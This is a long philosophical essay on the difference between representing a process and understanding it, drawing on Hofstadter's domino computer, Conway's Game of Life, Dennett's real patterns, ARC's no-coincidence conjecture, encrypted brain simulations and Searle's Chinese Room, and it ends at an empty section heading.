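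The main objection to Søndergaard's view comes from the history of astronomy. Copernicus's theory, which put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, at first predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred system. Wilkenfeld, who treated accuracy as a separate part of understanding in a 2017 paper, pointed out that if usefulness alone determined understanding, Ptolemy's followers would have understood the planets better than Copernicus did. Søndergaard is willing to accept this. He also suggests that one could count the usefulness a theory acquires later, in which case Copernicus would have had the better understanding. But then how well Copernicus understood the planets in his lifetime would depend on what other people did with his theory after his death.

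Kelp raises a different problem for any account that bases understanding on ability. He imagines an omniscient being that never draws an inference because it already knows the result. It seems to understand everything without being able to do anything with its knowledge. Søndergaard replies that people, unlike this being, can store only so much, so they depend on being able to work out the rest. That ability matters even more for a program too large to memorise.

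### A true account and a clear one

Some disagreements about understanding arise because the word has two senses. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish them in a reply to the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that the human mind cannot solve certain problems. In what they call the representational sense, a person understands something if she has a coherent set of beliefs about it that fits the facts. In the psychological sense, she understands a theory if it is intuitively clear to her, whether or not it is true. An astronomer today can understand Ptolemy's system in the psychological sense while knowing that the planets do not move that way.

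A person can have a true account of the squaring program without finding it clear. Here is one in algebra. Suppose that after k rounds, T holds k² and D holds 2k + 1. This is true at the start, when k is 0, T is 0 and D is 1. The next round adds D to T, which gives

k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².

It also adds 2 to D, which gives 2k + 3, or 2(k + 1) + 1. The pattern therefore continues from each round to the next, and when the program stops after N rounds, T holds N². A reader may accept each line, and use the result to work out what the program does with other starting numbers, but still feel that the squares appear by a trick.

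Vlerick and Boudry describe four combinations by what humans could ever achieve. The table applies them to one person's grasp of the squaring program.

| Does she have a true account? | Is the account clear to her? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She sees each round as adding a border to a square of pebbles. |
| Yes | No | She can follow and use the algebra, but the result still feels like a trick. |
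| No | Yes | She is sure that the program looks up its answers in a table. |
| No | No | She cannot explain the squares, and the correct explanation would make no sense to her. |

The student who has only memorised the five lines does not fit any of these rows. His text represents the program accurately, because it would be wrong if the program were different. But he has no account of why the outputs are squares, so he has nothing yet to find clear or unclear, and he does not understand the program in either sense. If someone showed him the pebbles, he might understand immediately.

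Vlerick and Boudry use quantum mechanics as their example of a true account that nobody finds clear, assuming the theory is true. It allows a particle to be in two places at once. Physicists may never find this intuitive, but they can use the theory's equations to describe the behaviour of such particles accurately. False accounts that people found clear are common in the history of science. Aristotle's physics, for example, made sense to people for centuries. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a feeling of clarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for representational understanding.

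That is a good reason not to trust the feeling, but a reader who finds the algebra baffling may lack more than that. She may have checked each equation without seeing what it contributes to the argument, and then her beliefs hardly form a coherent web.

### Why one domino never falls

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes how the computer tests whether a number is prime, meaning greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so a chain can carry one signal after another. The chains split, join and run in loops, and their timing determines how the signals affect one another.

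To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that test whether 2, 3, 5 and other numbers divide 641. If one does, a signal runs down a line of dominoes called the divisor stretch. If none does, the signal runs down the prime stretch. An observer watches a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls.

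One answer is that its neighbour never falls. This is true, but it only raises the same question about the neighbour. With enough patience the observer could trace the whole pattern of falling dominoes and confirm that it never reaches the one she is watching. Hofstadter's answer is that 641 is prime. Anyone can check this with nine divisions, because a number that is not prime must have a prime divisor no larger than its square root. The square root of 641 is a little over 25, and none of the primes up to 25 divides 641:

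| Divisor | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

This answer would also explain why the corresponding part of a computer made of water pipes or electronic switches stays inactive when it tests 641. It also shows how to make the domino fall. If the input stretch has 642 dominoes, the domino will fall because 2 divides 642. The observer who traced the pattern for 641 would have to trace it again for 642.

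The fact that 641 is prime explains the standing domino only if the network really tests for divisors. If someone had glued down the first domino in the divisor stretch, the others would stay up for any number, and the observer would have to look at individual dominoes to find out why. To understand the machine, she needs to know how its parts carry out the arithmetic.

According to *Going loopy over consciousness*, Physics World's review of the book, Hofstadter eventually disowns the argument because physical law alone would be enough to determine how the material moves. The reviewer accepts the argument and replies that physical laws don't push anything either, since they are also only predictions and explanations. Hofstadter's doubt is about what causes the dominoes to move, but even if physical law determines every movement, a person who knows only the movements still cannot say what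 would happen with another number.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

The difference between following the dominoes and knowing what they compute also appears in mathematics. Gupta and Pruthi point out that a correctly executed computation is a kind of proof that its output follows from its input. Checking a proof line by line is therefore much like checking a program's local steps.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means examining each step and finding it correct. He wrote in *Science and Method* that for some people it does, but that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". The order seems arbitrary to them until they see how the steps serve the purpose of the proof.

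Gupta and Pruthi's example is a proof that the mathematician Don Zagier published in 1990 and managed to fit into one sentence. It concerns primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and shows that each is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 is 9 + 4, and 641 is 625 + 16. For a prime p, the proof considers all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

x² + 4yz = p.

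For 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that pairs the triples and always leaves exactly one over, so their number must be odd. For 13, the rule pairs (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1) and leaves (1, 1, 3). He then pairs the triples again by swapping y and z. Since their number is odd, this must also leave at least one over, and a triple is left over only if y equals z. For that triple, p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares. For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 3² + 2².

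A patient reader can check all of this but may not see how Zagier found his pairing rule. The rule has three cases, one of which turns (x, y, z) into (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) whenever x is less than y − z. Anyone can confirm by substitution that the rule works. Gupta and Pruthi report that many mathematicians can verify the proof easily but struggle to understand it.

These mathematicians' lack of understanding shows in what they can and can't do. Gupta and Pruthi draw on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who lists abilities that go with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why it was natural to try and outlining the whole strategy. Zagier's strategy is easy to outline. One pairing shows that the number of triples is odd, so the other must leave a triple unpaired. It is much harder to explain why anyone would think of the three-case rule. A reader can therefore understand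 how the proof works as a whole without understanding where that rule comes from.

Gupta and Pruthi's third example, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. This is easy to picture but seems arbitrary until one learns that he was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. Programs often contain lines that seem arbitrary in the same way. An instruction to subtract 1 from a date may look like a mistake to a reader who does not know that another part of the program numbers the days from 0.

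### Could one simply keep track of primality as well?

Gupta and Pruthi use these examples to argue that having a "world model" is not the same as understanding. A world model is an internal representation that keeps track of objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. Many researchers hope to find world models inside AI systems, and some take them as a sign that a system understands the world as people do. A world model of Hofstadter's computer would record which dominoes are standing and predict which will fall next. A world model of a proof would record which statements have been established and which follow from them. Gupta and Pruthi argue that either could be complete and still leave out what a person who understands the machine or the proof has grasped. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand things.

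An obvious objection is that the world model tracks the wrong states. It could include "641 is prime" as another state, connected to the states of the dominoes. It would then seem to contain the fact that explains why the domino stays up.

Gupta and Pruthi reply that the idea of a world model loses its content if mathematical properties, strategies and motives can all count as states. Whenever someone shows that a world model falls short of understanding, a defender of the idea can add whatever was missing to the model. No example could then refute the claim that understanding consists in having a world model. The explanation also becomes circular, because it says only that a model captures understanding once someone has put understanding into it.

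This is a fair criticism of world models as a general theory of understanding. It is less convincing against the claim that a particular person or system tracks a particular abstract property, because researchers can test such claims. Gupta and Pruthi describe one such test, in which researchers trained a language model on the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The researchers might not have found the board, and a similar search for primality could also fail.

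Even then, it would matter how the new state was connected to the others. A person who writes "prime" beside the number 641 has only stored one more fact. If she also knows which loop tests which divisor, she can predict that the domino that signals a divisor will fall for 642 and stay up for 643, which is also prime. If it fell for 641, she would know the machine was faulty and could look for the loop that had wrongly registered a divisor.

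## Noticing what a process does as a whole

An observer could watch every domino in Hofstadter's machine without suspecting that it tests for primes, and she would then have no reason to look for the loops that test the divisors. Noticing a global property is easier than understanding it. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave 1. Below 100, thirteen primes leave 3 and eleven leave 1, and the primes that leave 1 do not become more numerous until 26,861. Anyone with a long list of primes can see this pattern without knowing why it happens.

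A person can also know every step of a process and miss what it does. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) recalls learning enough French to read simple sentences, but not enough to conceive of the different genres of French literature.

### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway invented a process in which this happens very easily, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, described it to a wide audience. The Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each tick of a clock, all the cells change together according to one rule:

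- a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick;
- a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is;
- a cell with any other number of neighbours on will be off.

Here are four ticks of a pattern known as the glider, with # for a cell that is on:

```
start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
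# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the cell in the top row has only one neighbour on, so it turns off. The leftmost cell in the second row is off but has three neighbours on, so it turns on. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. On an otherwise empty grid, the shape will keep travelling diagonally for ever, although the cells themselves stay in place.

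The movement is obvious in the picture. If someone numbers the cells from 1 to 16, row by row, the same history looks like this:

| Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 5, 7, 10, 11, 14 | 7, 9, 11, 14, 15 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 15 | 7, 12, 14, 15, 16 |

The table is complete, so a person who memorised it would represent the process perfectly. But few people would notice that each number in the last column is 5 more than the matching number in the first.

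Gliders can carry information. A larger pattern called a gun emits them at regular intervals, so a glider that arrives on time can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders destroy each other if they meet at right angles in a certain way. If a stream carrying a message A crosses the steady stream from a gun, the gun's gliders survive only where A has gaps, so the gun's stream carries the opposite of A. If this altered stream then crosses a message B, a glider in B survives only where the altered stream has a gap, which is where A had a glider. What is left of B has a 1 exactly where A and B both had a 1.

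These two operations, "not" and "and", are enough to build any circuit. With suitable patterns for memory, a large enough arrangement can run any program. Every cell still follows the same rule about two and three neighbours, whichever program is running.

### Are the patterns there before anyone notices them?

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the Game of Life to argue that a pattern can be real even if nobody has found it. He begins with a simpler case, a rectangle of 900 dots that form five black bars, except that some of the dots are wrong. A list giving the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule for the bars and listing the nine exceptions at ten bits each takes far fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can come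 up with it.

If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions one by one takes 2,250 bits, far more than the full list. A code that exploits the fact that most dots are right needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern by Dennett's definition.

Whether people notice a pattern depends on how the data is displayed and what they already know. Dennett points out that the bars are very hard to detect if someone divides the 900 bits into groups of four and writes one symbol for each group, because the bars follow a rhythm of ten, which is not a multiple of four. Expert chess players remember positions from real games much better than random arrangements of the same pieces, while novices find both equally hard.

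Dennett then imagines a Game of Life pattern that plays chess against itself. He cites a calculation that a self-copying pattern containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. A viewer far enough away to see all of it would see a hazy glow instead of individual gliders. Someone with no idea that such a pattern could exist would almost certainly learn nothing by looking at it. But a viewer who guessed that it was playing chess, and worked out which gliders stood for which moves, could often predict what it would do by thinking of a good move for White. The alternative is to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or very roughly 10<sup>18</sup> local steps. The chess prediction is less certain, since the program may play badly or a stray glider may break the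 machine.

One objection to Dennett's definition is that it makes too many patterns real. Dennett describes two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, and Dennett says there may be no ground for calling one of them wrong. The philosopher James McAllister raised a similar problem for the view that data are evidence for a fairly small number of phenomena. If data contain many patterns, it is unclear which of them are evidence for a phenomenon. Dennett answers that the choice of pattern depends on people's interests, how much harm errors do them, and how much effort calculation takes. This is reasonable for programs, because an engineer repairing the Life machine needs to think about gliders, while someone playing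 chess against it needs to think about chess.

The random-number generator in an ordinary computer, which Dennett mentions in a footnote, is a harder case for him. It is a short program that produces a long series of digits that look random. By his definition the digits have a real pattern, because the program is a short description of them, but a person who has only the digits may have no practical way to discover it. Dennett thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern", and says that a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. But his test requires only that a short description exists, so a pattern can pass even if no one is able to notice it.

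### Weak emergence

Mark Bedau, a philosopher who works on artificial life, tried to explain what is special about large-scale patterns by how people can derive them. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rules for the parts, but people can derive it only by simulating the system. For example, the R-pentomino, a Life pattern that starts with five cells, grows and changes chaotically for 1,103 ticks before settling into a few stable or repeating shapes and some departing gliders. People found that number by running the pattern.

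McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its parts lack, and says that nobody has established whether being unpredictable or irreducible is necessary or sufficient for emergence. The glider shows that needing a simulation is not necessary. It moves and its cells do not, but four ticks of calculation are enough to prove that after four million ticks on an empty grid it will be a million cells lower and a million cells further right. Needing a simulation is not sufficient either. Running the R-pentomino may be the only way to find out whether a particular cell is on at tick 900, but being on is not an emergent property, because a single cell can be on.

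Bedau could reply that he was defining only one kind of emergence, but then we learn little about noticing from his definition. Anyone watching the R-pentomino can notice that it has settled down, though few would have predicted when it would. The chess player is the opposite case. Most viewers would never notice the game, but someone who did might find the next move easy to predict.

### Inside Leibniz's mill

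In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, then imagined it enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines.

Readers often take the story as an argument that the machine does not perceive anything:

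1. Enlarging the machine in proportion does not change whether it perceives.
2. The visitor can see every part and every movement.
3. She sees only parts pushing one another.
4. If the machine perceived anything, she would see the perception there.
5. Therefore the machine does not perceive anything.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Leibniz designed a calculating machine that could multiply. If someone enlarged it to the size of a mill, a visitor would see drums turning gears, but she would not see a multiplication alongside them. If we replace "perceives" with "multiplies", Leibniz's argument concludes that the machine does not multiply, which is false. To notice the multiplication, the visitor would have to know which wheel positions stand for which digits, and compare the positions before and after a run. Similarly, Dennett stresses that nothing in the Game of Life is hidden from view,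 yet a person could watch the chess-playing pattern for years without noticing that it plays chess.

A defender of Leibniz can say that perception is different from multiplication. Once somebody explains the wheels, the visitor can work out that the machine must multiply. Leibniz himself claimed that she would find nothing to *explain* a perception, and many philosophers think that even a complete account of the parts and what they do would leave open whether the machine feels anything. This argument is more serious, but it needs a different fourth premise: if the workings of the parts amounted to perception, a full account of them would explain why. The visitor's failure to see perception on her tour is no evidence for that premise, because she would fail to see multiplication too. Rejecting the original premise also does not show that any machine perceives.

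### Finding and checking

The visitor to the mill may not know what to look for, but even someone who knows exactly what to look for and has full access to the machine may be unable to find it.

Suppose a circuit made of "and", "or" and "not" gates has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output, and we want to know whether any combination of inputs makes it output 1. If somebody supplies a combination that does, anyone can check it by working through the gates, which takes less than 17 minutes for 1,000 gates at one a second. Otherwise, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations to try, or about 1.3×10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Clever methods work well on many circuits, but nobody knows one that is fast on all of them. Most theorists suspect that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

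Whether a circuit can ever output 1 is a global property, and finding one input that produces 1 proves that it can. Proving that a circuit never outputs 1 is harder, because no single input is enough to show it. Some of these circuits have a short proof, for example that the last gate outputs 1 only if some input is both 0 and 1. Nobody knows whether every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof.

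### Does every surprising property have a reason?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. The center studies how to make AI systems safe and wants to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks.

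The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which one can always work out a gate's input from its output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a checking algorithm V that takes C and a string of bits π, called the advice, and runs in polynomial time (the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of what it receives), such that:

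- for every C with property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of the corresponding outputs has a chance of 2<sup>−n</sup> of ending in n zeros too. The chance that none of them does is about

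(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2n</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>.

If we treat the circuit as a random shuffling of all possible strings, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs for n = 10, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 10<sup>444</sup>. But simple circuits can easily have property P. A circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones, and this explanation is complete.

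Deciding whether a reversible circuit has property P can be as hard as deciding whether an ordinary circuit ever outputs 1. For any ordinary circuit with an n-bit input x, we can build a reversible circuit that acts on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The reversible circuit changes nothing if the ordinary circuit outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z if it outputs 0. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros only when the ordinary circuit outputs 1. The reversible circuit therefore has property P exactly when the ordinary circuit never outputs 1.

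If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a short piece of advice that a fast checker would accept. Neyman hopes the advice would identify the structure responsible for the property, though the conjecture does not require this. The conjecture also does not provide a way to find the advice, and a person might be unable to understand the advice. The center wants to use explanations in automatic safety checks, and says it is not looking for ones that humans can understand.

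Advice is weaker evidence than a proof, since V may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P, by the same reasoning as before. V has to accept every circuit that has P, so it may have to accept all circuits of this kind. Replacing 99 per cent with 100 per cent would rule out such mistakes, but the conjecture would then imply that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short, checkable proof of this, which most theorists doubt. Neyman also expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance.

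awestover, in *refuting NCP*, suspects that the principle holds for many systems that are roughly compressible, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. A sceptic can accept that most surprising properties people have met in mathematics turned out to have reasons, and reply that people tend to meet the ones with reasons short enough to find. The center itself treats the conjecture as open. It says that a refutation might make it lose faith in its belief that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

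### A brain simulation that nobody can read

Encryption can hide what a process does from someone who can see every step. Fully homomorphic encryption, which the computer scientist Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is the number 101. To encrypt a bit, one adds to it a small even number and a multiple of the key. The bit 1 might become 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714, or 1 + 4 + 4 × 101 = 409.

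Someone without the key can add 409 and 714 to get 1,123, or multiply them to get 292,026. The owner divides the result by the key, 101, and checks whether the remainder is odd. The sum leaves 12, which is even, so it stands for 0. The product leaves 35, which is odd, so it stands for 1. The owner can therefore learn from the sum whether two bits differ, and from the product whether both are 1. These two operations are enough to run any circuit, provided that the sums and products of the remainders stay smaller than the key. Real schemes use far larger numbers and have ways to keep the remainders small enough, and nobody knows a fast way to read the bits without the key.

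In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Scott Aaronson described a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of a person's brain, runs it in encrypted form, and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Does running the simulation produce the person's consciousness?

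A clerk who carried out the simulation by hand would have a record of every state. A commenter on a later essay about this case pointed out that anyone trying to make sense of a brain would want to see its inputs and outputs, and to notice when it returned to a similar state. Encryption prevents both. A viewer can spot a glider only because its shape recurs, but in the toy scheme 1 can appear as 714 at one moment and 409 at the next, so a recurring state does not look the same.

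Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into lasting large-scale records. On this view the encrypted brain "might no longer work", because we can't assume that the encryption would cover the microscopic events, which would leak information. He doesn't claim to know that the view is correct and admits that he has no convincing independent argument for it, but he recommends it because it would solve several puzzles about copied and simulated minds at once.

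Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, concludes that the encrypted brain probably is conscious. She assumes that mental states are real, that the physical state of the world determines them, and that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. Suppose a company encrypts a simulated worker, keeps the key beside the computer, and decrypts the finished work. The work might include papers about consciousness, and Taylor finds it hard to believe that encryption alone would have removed the worker's experience. If the company then moves the key a light-year away, one centimetre at a time, it seems absurd that any single centimetre would stop the computer from being conscious. Destroying the key at that distance should not matter either, because whether the computer is conscious should not depend on a distant event that has no effect on it.

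Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, would reject her assumption about digital computers. They hold that consciousness depends on a physical system's causal powers, which a simulation does not reproduce, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer. On their view, a simulation of a brain lacks that brain's consciousness whether or not it is encrypted.

Taylor also concludes that the encrypted mind could know things, such as the contents of its own experience, that nobody could work out in a reasonable time from a complete physical description of the present. She sees three possibilities: even complete knowledge of reality would not allow anyone to work out these mental states efficiently; reality has more computing power than physics; or reality contains information that physics leaves out. She favours one of the last two, either of which would make strict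 physicalism false, though she writes that she does not know what to think.

One commenter objected that Taylor's reasoning would also apply to a rainbow. The physical state of the air and light determines how the rainbow looks to an observer, and although calculating its appearance from that state may be impractical, nobody concludes that the rainbow exceeds physics. Taylor replied that it is unclear whether the rainbow is hard to calculate in this sense, and that any account has to cover both cases. The objection still seems right that difficulty of calculation alone does not show that something is missing from the physical facts. A large number determines its prime factors even when nobody can find them quickly. Taylor thinks experiences are different because someone has access to them, which suggests that some process computed them. But the encrypted computer did carry out a computation,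 in a form that outsiders cannot read.

Aaronson returned to the subject in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, which describes a thought experiment from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. She replaces her brain with a computer simulation, encrypts it with the same key, and has the simulated Alice read the emails. If the simulated Alice is conscious, she knows what the emails say, but extracting what she knows would take as long as breaking the code. Aaronson thinks that whether she has really read them is a question for philosophy of mind and no longer for physics.

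In a comment on the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the encrypted Alice experiences nothing. On her account, the universe runs a program only if its physical history would have been different if the program had produced different outputs, judged by what Alice knows about physics and mathematics. Without the decryption key, Alice cannot predict how her possible actions would relate to the states of the computer, so by this test the universe is not running her. Kosoy called the argument an informal sketch and said Alice might have experiences if she knew the key. Whether Alice knows the key could therefore determine whether she is conscious on Kosoy's account, while in Taylor's argument the key is irrelevant to whether the computation is conscious.

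## Running a memorised program: the Chinese Room

Taylor and Kosoy disagree about a computer whose workings nobody outside can read. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a case with nothing hidden, in which a man carries out every step of a program himself and still has no idea what it is about. Searle used the case to argue against strong AI, his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things.

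Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program of this kind could answer that he did not, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle supposes that he is alone in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he follows a set of rules in English to match the symbols by their shapes and choose which ones to hand back in response to the third batch. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and his replies answers. Eventually the answers become as good as a native speaker's. Searle says it is obvious that he still wouldn't understand a word of the story. He concludes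 that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing had already written a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing that the symbols were chess moves. Searle added the claim that we can learn something about every machine that follows a set of rules from the ignorance of a person who follows them.

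### The man who memorises the room

The most common objection, which Searle named the systems reply, accepts that the man understands no Chinese. It points out that he is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and it says that the whole system understands. Searle answered by getting rid of everything except the man:

1. The man could memorise the rules and the symbols, and do all the calculations in his head.
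2. Nothing in the system would then be outside him.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. So nothing in the system would understand Chinese.

The man who has memorised the program could even leave the room and work outdoors. Searle was embarrassed even to answer the objection, because he found it so implausible that a man who knows no Chinese could come to understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Two of his critics, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, at first misquoted this phrase as "a few slips of paper". In the quarrel that followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982, they corrected the phrase but refused to change anything else in their criticism. They thought either phrase was badly misleading about how much paper there would be.

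### Could anyone memorise it?

In their reply to Searle's article, reprinted in *The Mind's I* (1981), Hofstadter and Dennett objected that Searle switches programs partway through. He begins with Schank's, which could answer a few kinds of question about a few kinds of story. Working through such a program by hand would take days, weeks or months of tedious work. He then moves without comment to a program that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and cannot tell it from a person. Hofstadter and Dennett guessed that this program would fill "millions, if not billions, of pages", and the man would have to find any line of it instantly. They argued that a reader who kept this in mind would see that nearly all the understanding must be in the symbols, and almost none in the man.

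Storage is only part of the difficulty. Reading the parameters of a current language model once would take tens of thousands of years, and the man also has to run the program. Suppose it is a model that uses 49 billion of its parameters each time it produces a fragment of a word. Each of these takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one fragment takes

2 × 49,000,000,000 = 98,000,000,000 operations.

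At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need about 3,100 years for each fragment and 62,000 years for a sentence of 20 fragments. That rate is generous, since many of the multiplications involve numbers with several digits. Long before such models existed, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter from Hans Moravec*, put the human's task at "maybe 50,000 years of rote work".

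Searle's memorised version of the Chinese Room removes the man's scratch paper, which an ordinary person needs to execute a long program. A language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers to produce each fragment of text, and the man would have to keep them in a working memory that holds three to five chunks.

Some critics suggested a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in water pipes arranged like that brain. He added that the man could, in principle, perform all the firings in his imagination instead. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At one operation a second, imagining a single second of the Chinese speaker's brain activity would take about 32 million years.

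Searle's argument requires only that the man could do this in principle. He says the argument does not depend on the details of Schank's program and applies to any program that simulates a mind. With more rules, the man would have more shapes to match, but he still would not know what any of them mean.

This is a good answer to anyone who says the man would start to understand Chinese if the rulebook were long enough. But Hofstadter and Dennett had a different objection. They thought readers feel sure there is no understanding because they picture a man with a manageable pile of paper, and that this feeling is worthless for a system billions of times larger.

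The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated the same point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark, so the man concludes that Maxwell was wrong. But the waves he makes are invisible because he can wave the magnet only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second.

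A defender of Searle can reply that physicists have a theory they can use to calculate how fast the magnet would have to move, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol matching turns into understanding. That is true, so the magnet story gives no reason to think the room understands. But the story still weakens Searle's case, because he wanted to show that the room does not understand, and a strong feeling about an unfamiliar scale is poor evidence for that.

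Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could steer a body through a changing world, so he thinks there is a good sense in which only the fast one has a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees that slowness rules out thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports him. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than people do, that would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, even if speed matters for survival, as Dennett argues. A man who needs 62,000 years for a sentence is useless in conversation, but his speed alone doesn't settle whether anything in the process understands Chinese.

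### The capacity dilemma

These figures create a dilemma for Searle. An ordinary man cannot hold or run the program in his head, so nobody can appeal to what he would understand while doing so. If Searle gives the man enough memory, concentration and lifespan for the task, readers no longer know what the man would notice, because they have never met anyone like him.

The program has to answer questions about sums, as any Chinese speaker could. A man whose mind was enlarged enough to keep all the relevant rules in view might see that ten of the symbols behave as digits do, and he would then know the Chinese for "seven". Arithmetic is unusually easy to recognise from its structure alone, and he could hardly identify the word for "hamburger" the same way. But Searle also lets the man go outdoors. The philosopher Tim Crane argues that if he acted among Chinese people, he would soon realise what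 the symbols mean. He could learn the word for "hamburger", for instance, by seeing what he was served after writing it.

Searle's defenders can say that thought experiments are allowed to idealise. Physicists reach correct conclusions by reasoning about frictionless surfaces, even though nobody can make one. This works because they know how friction affects a moving body and can allow for it when they return to real surfaces. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a vastly larger memory would affect a person's ability to notice things.

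Searle could instead specify which of the man's abilities he is enlarging. Suppose the man gets unlimited storage, unlimited time and perfect accuracy, but can still consider only four chunks at once, has little curiosity and stays indoors. He would very probably learn no Chinese, so Searle can keep his claim about him. But with such a narrow view, he would also miss almost anything else the program did as a whole. If the rules played chess or tested numbers for divisors, he could follow them for centuries without finding out. We could have predicted his ignorance without asking whether anything in the process understands Chinese, so it can hardly help to answer that question.

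### From the man to what is inside him

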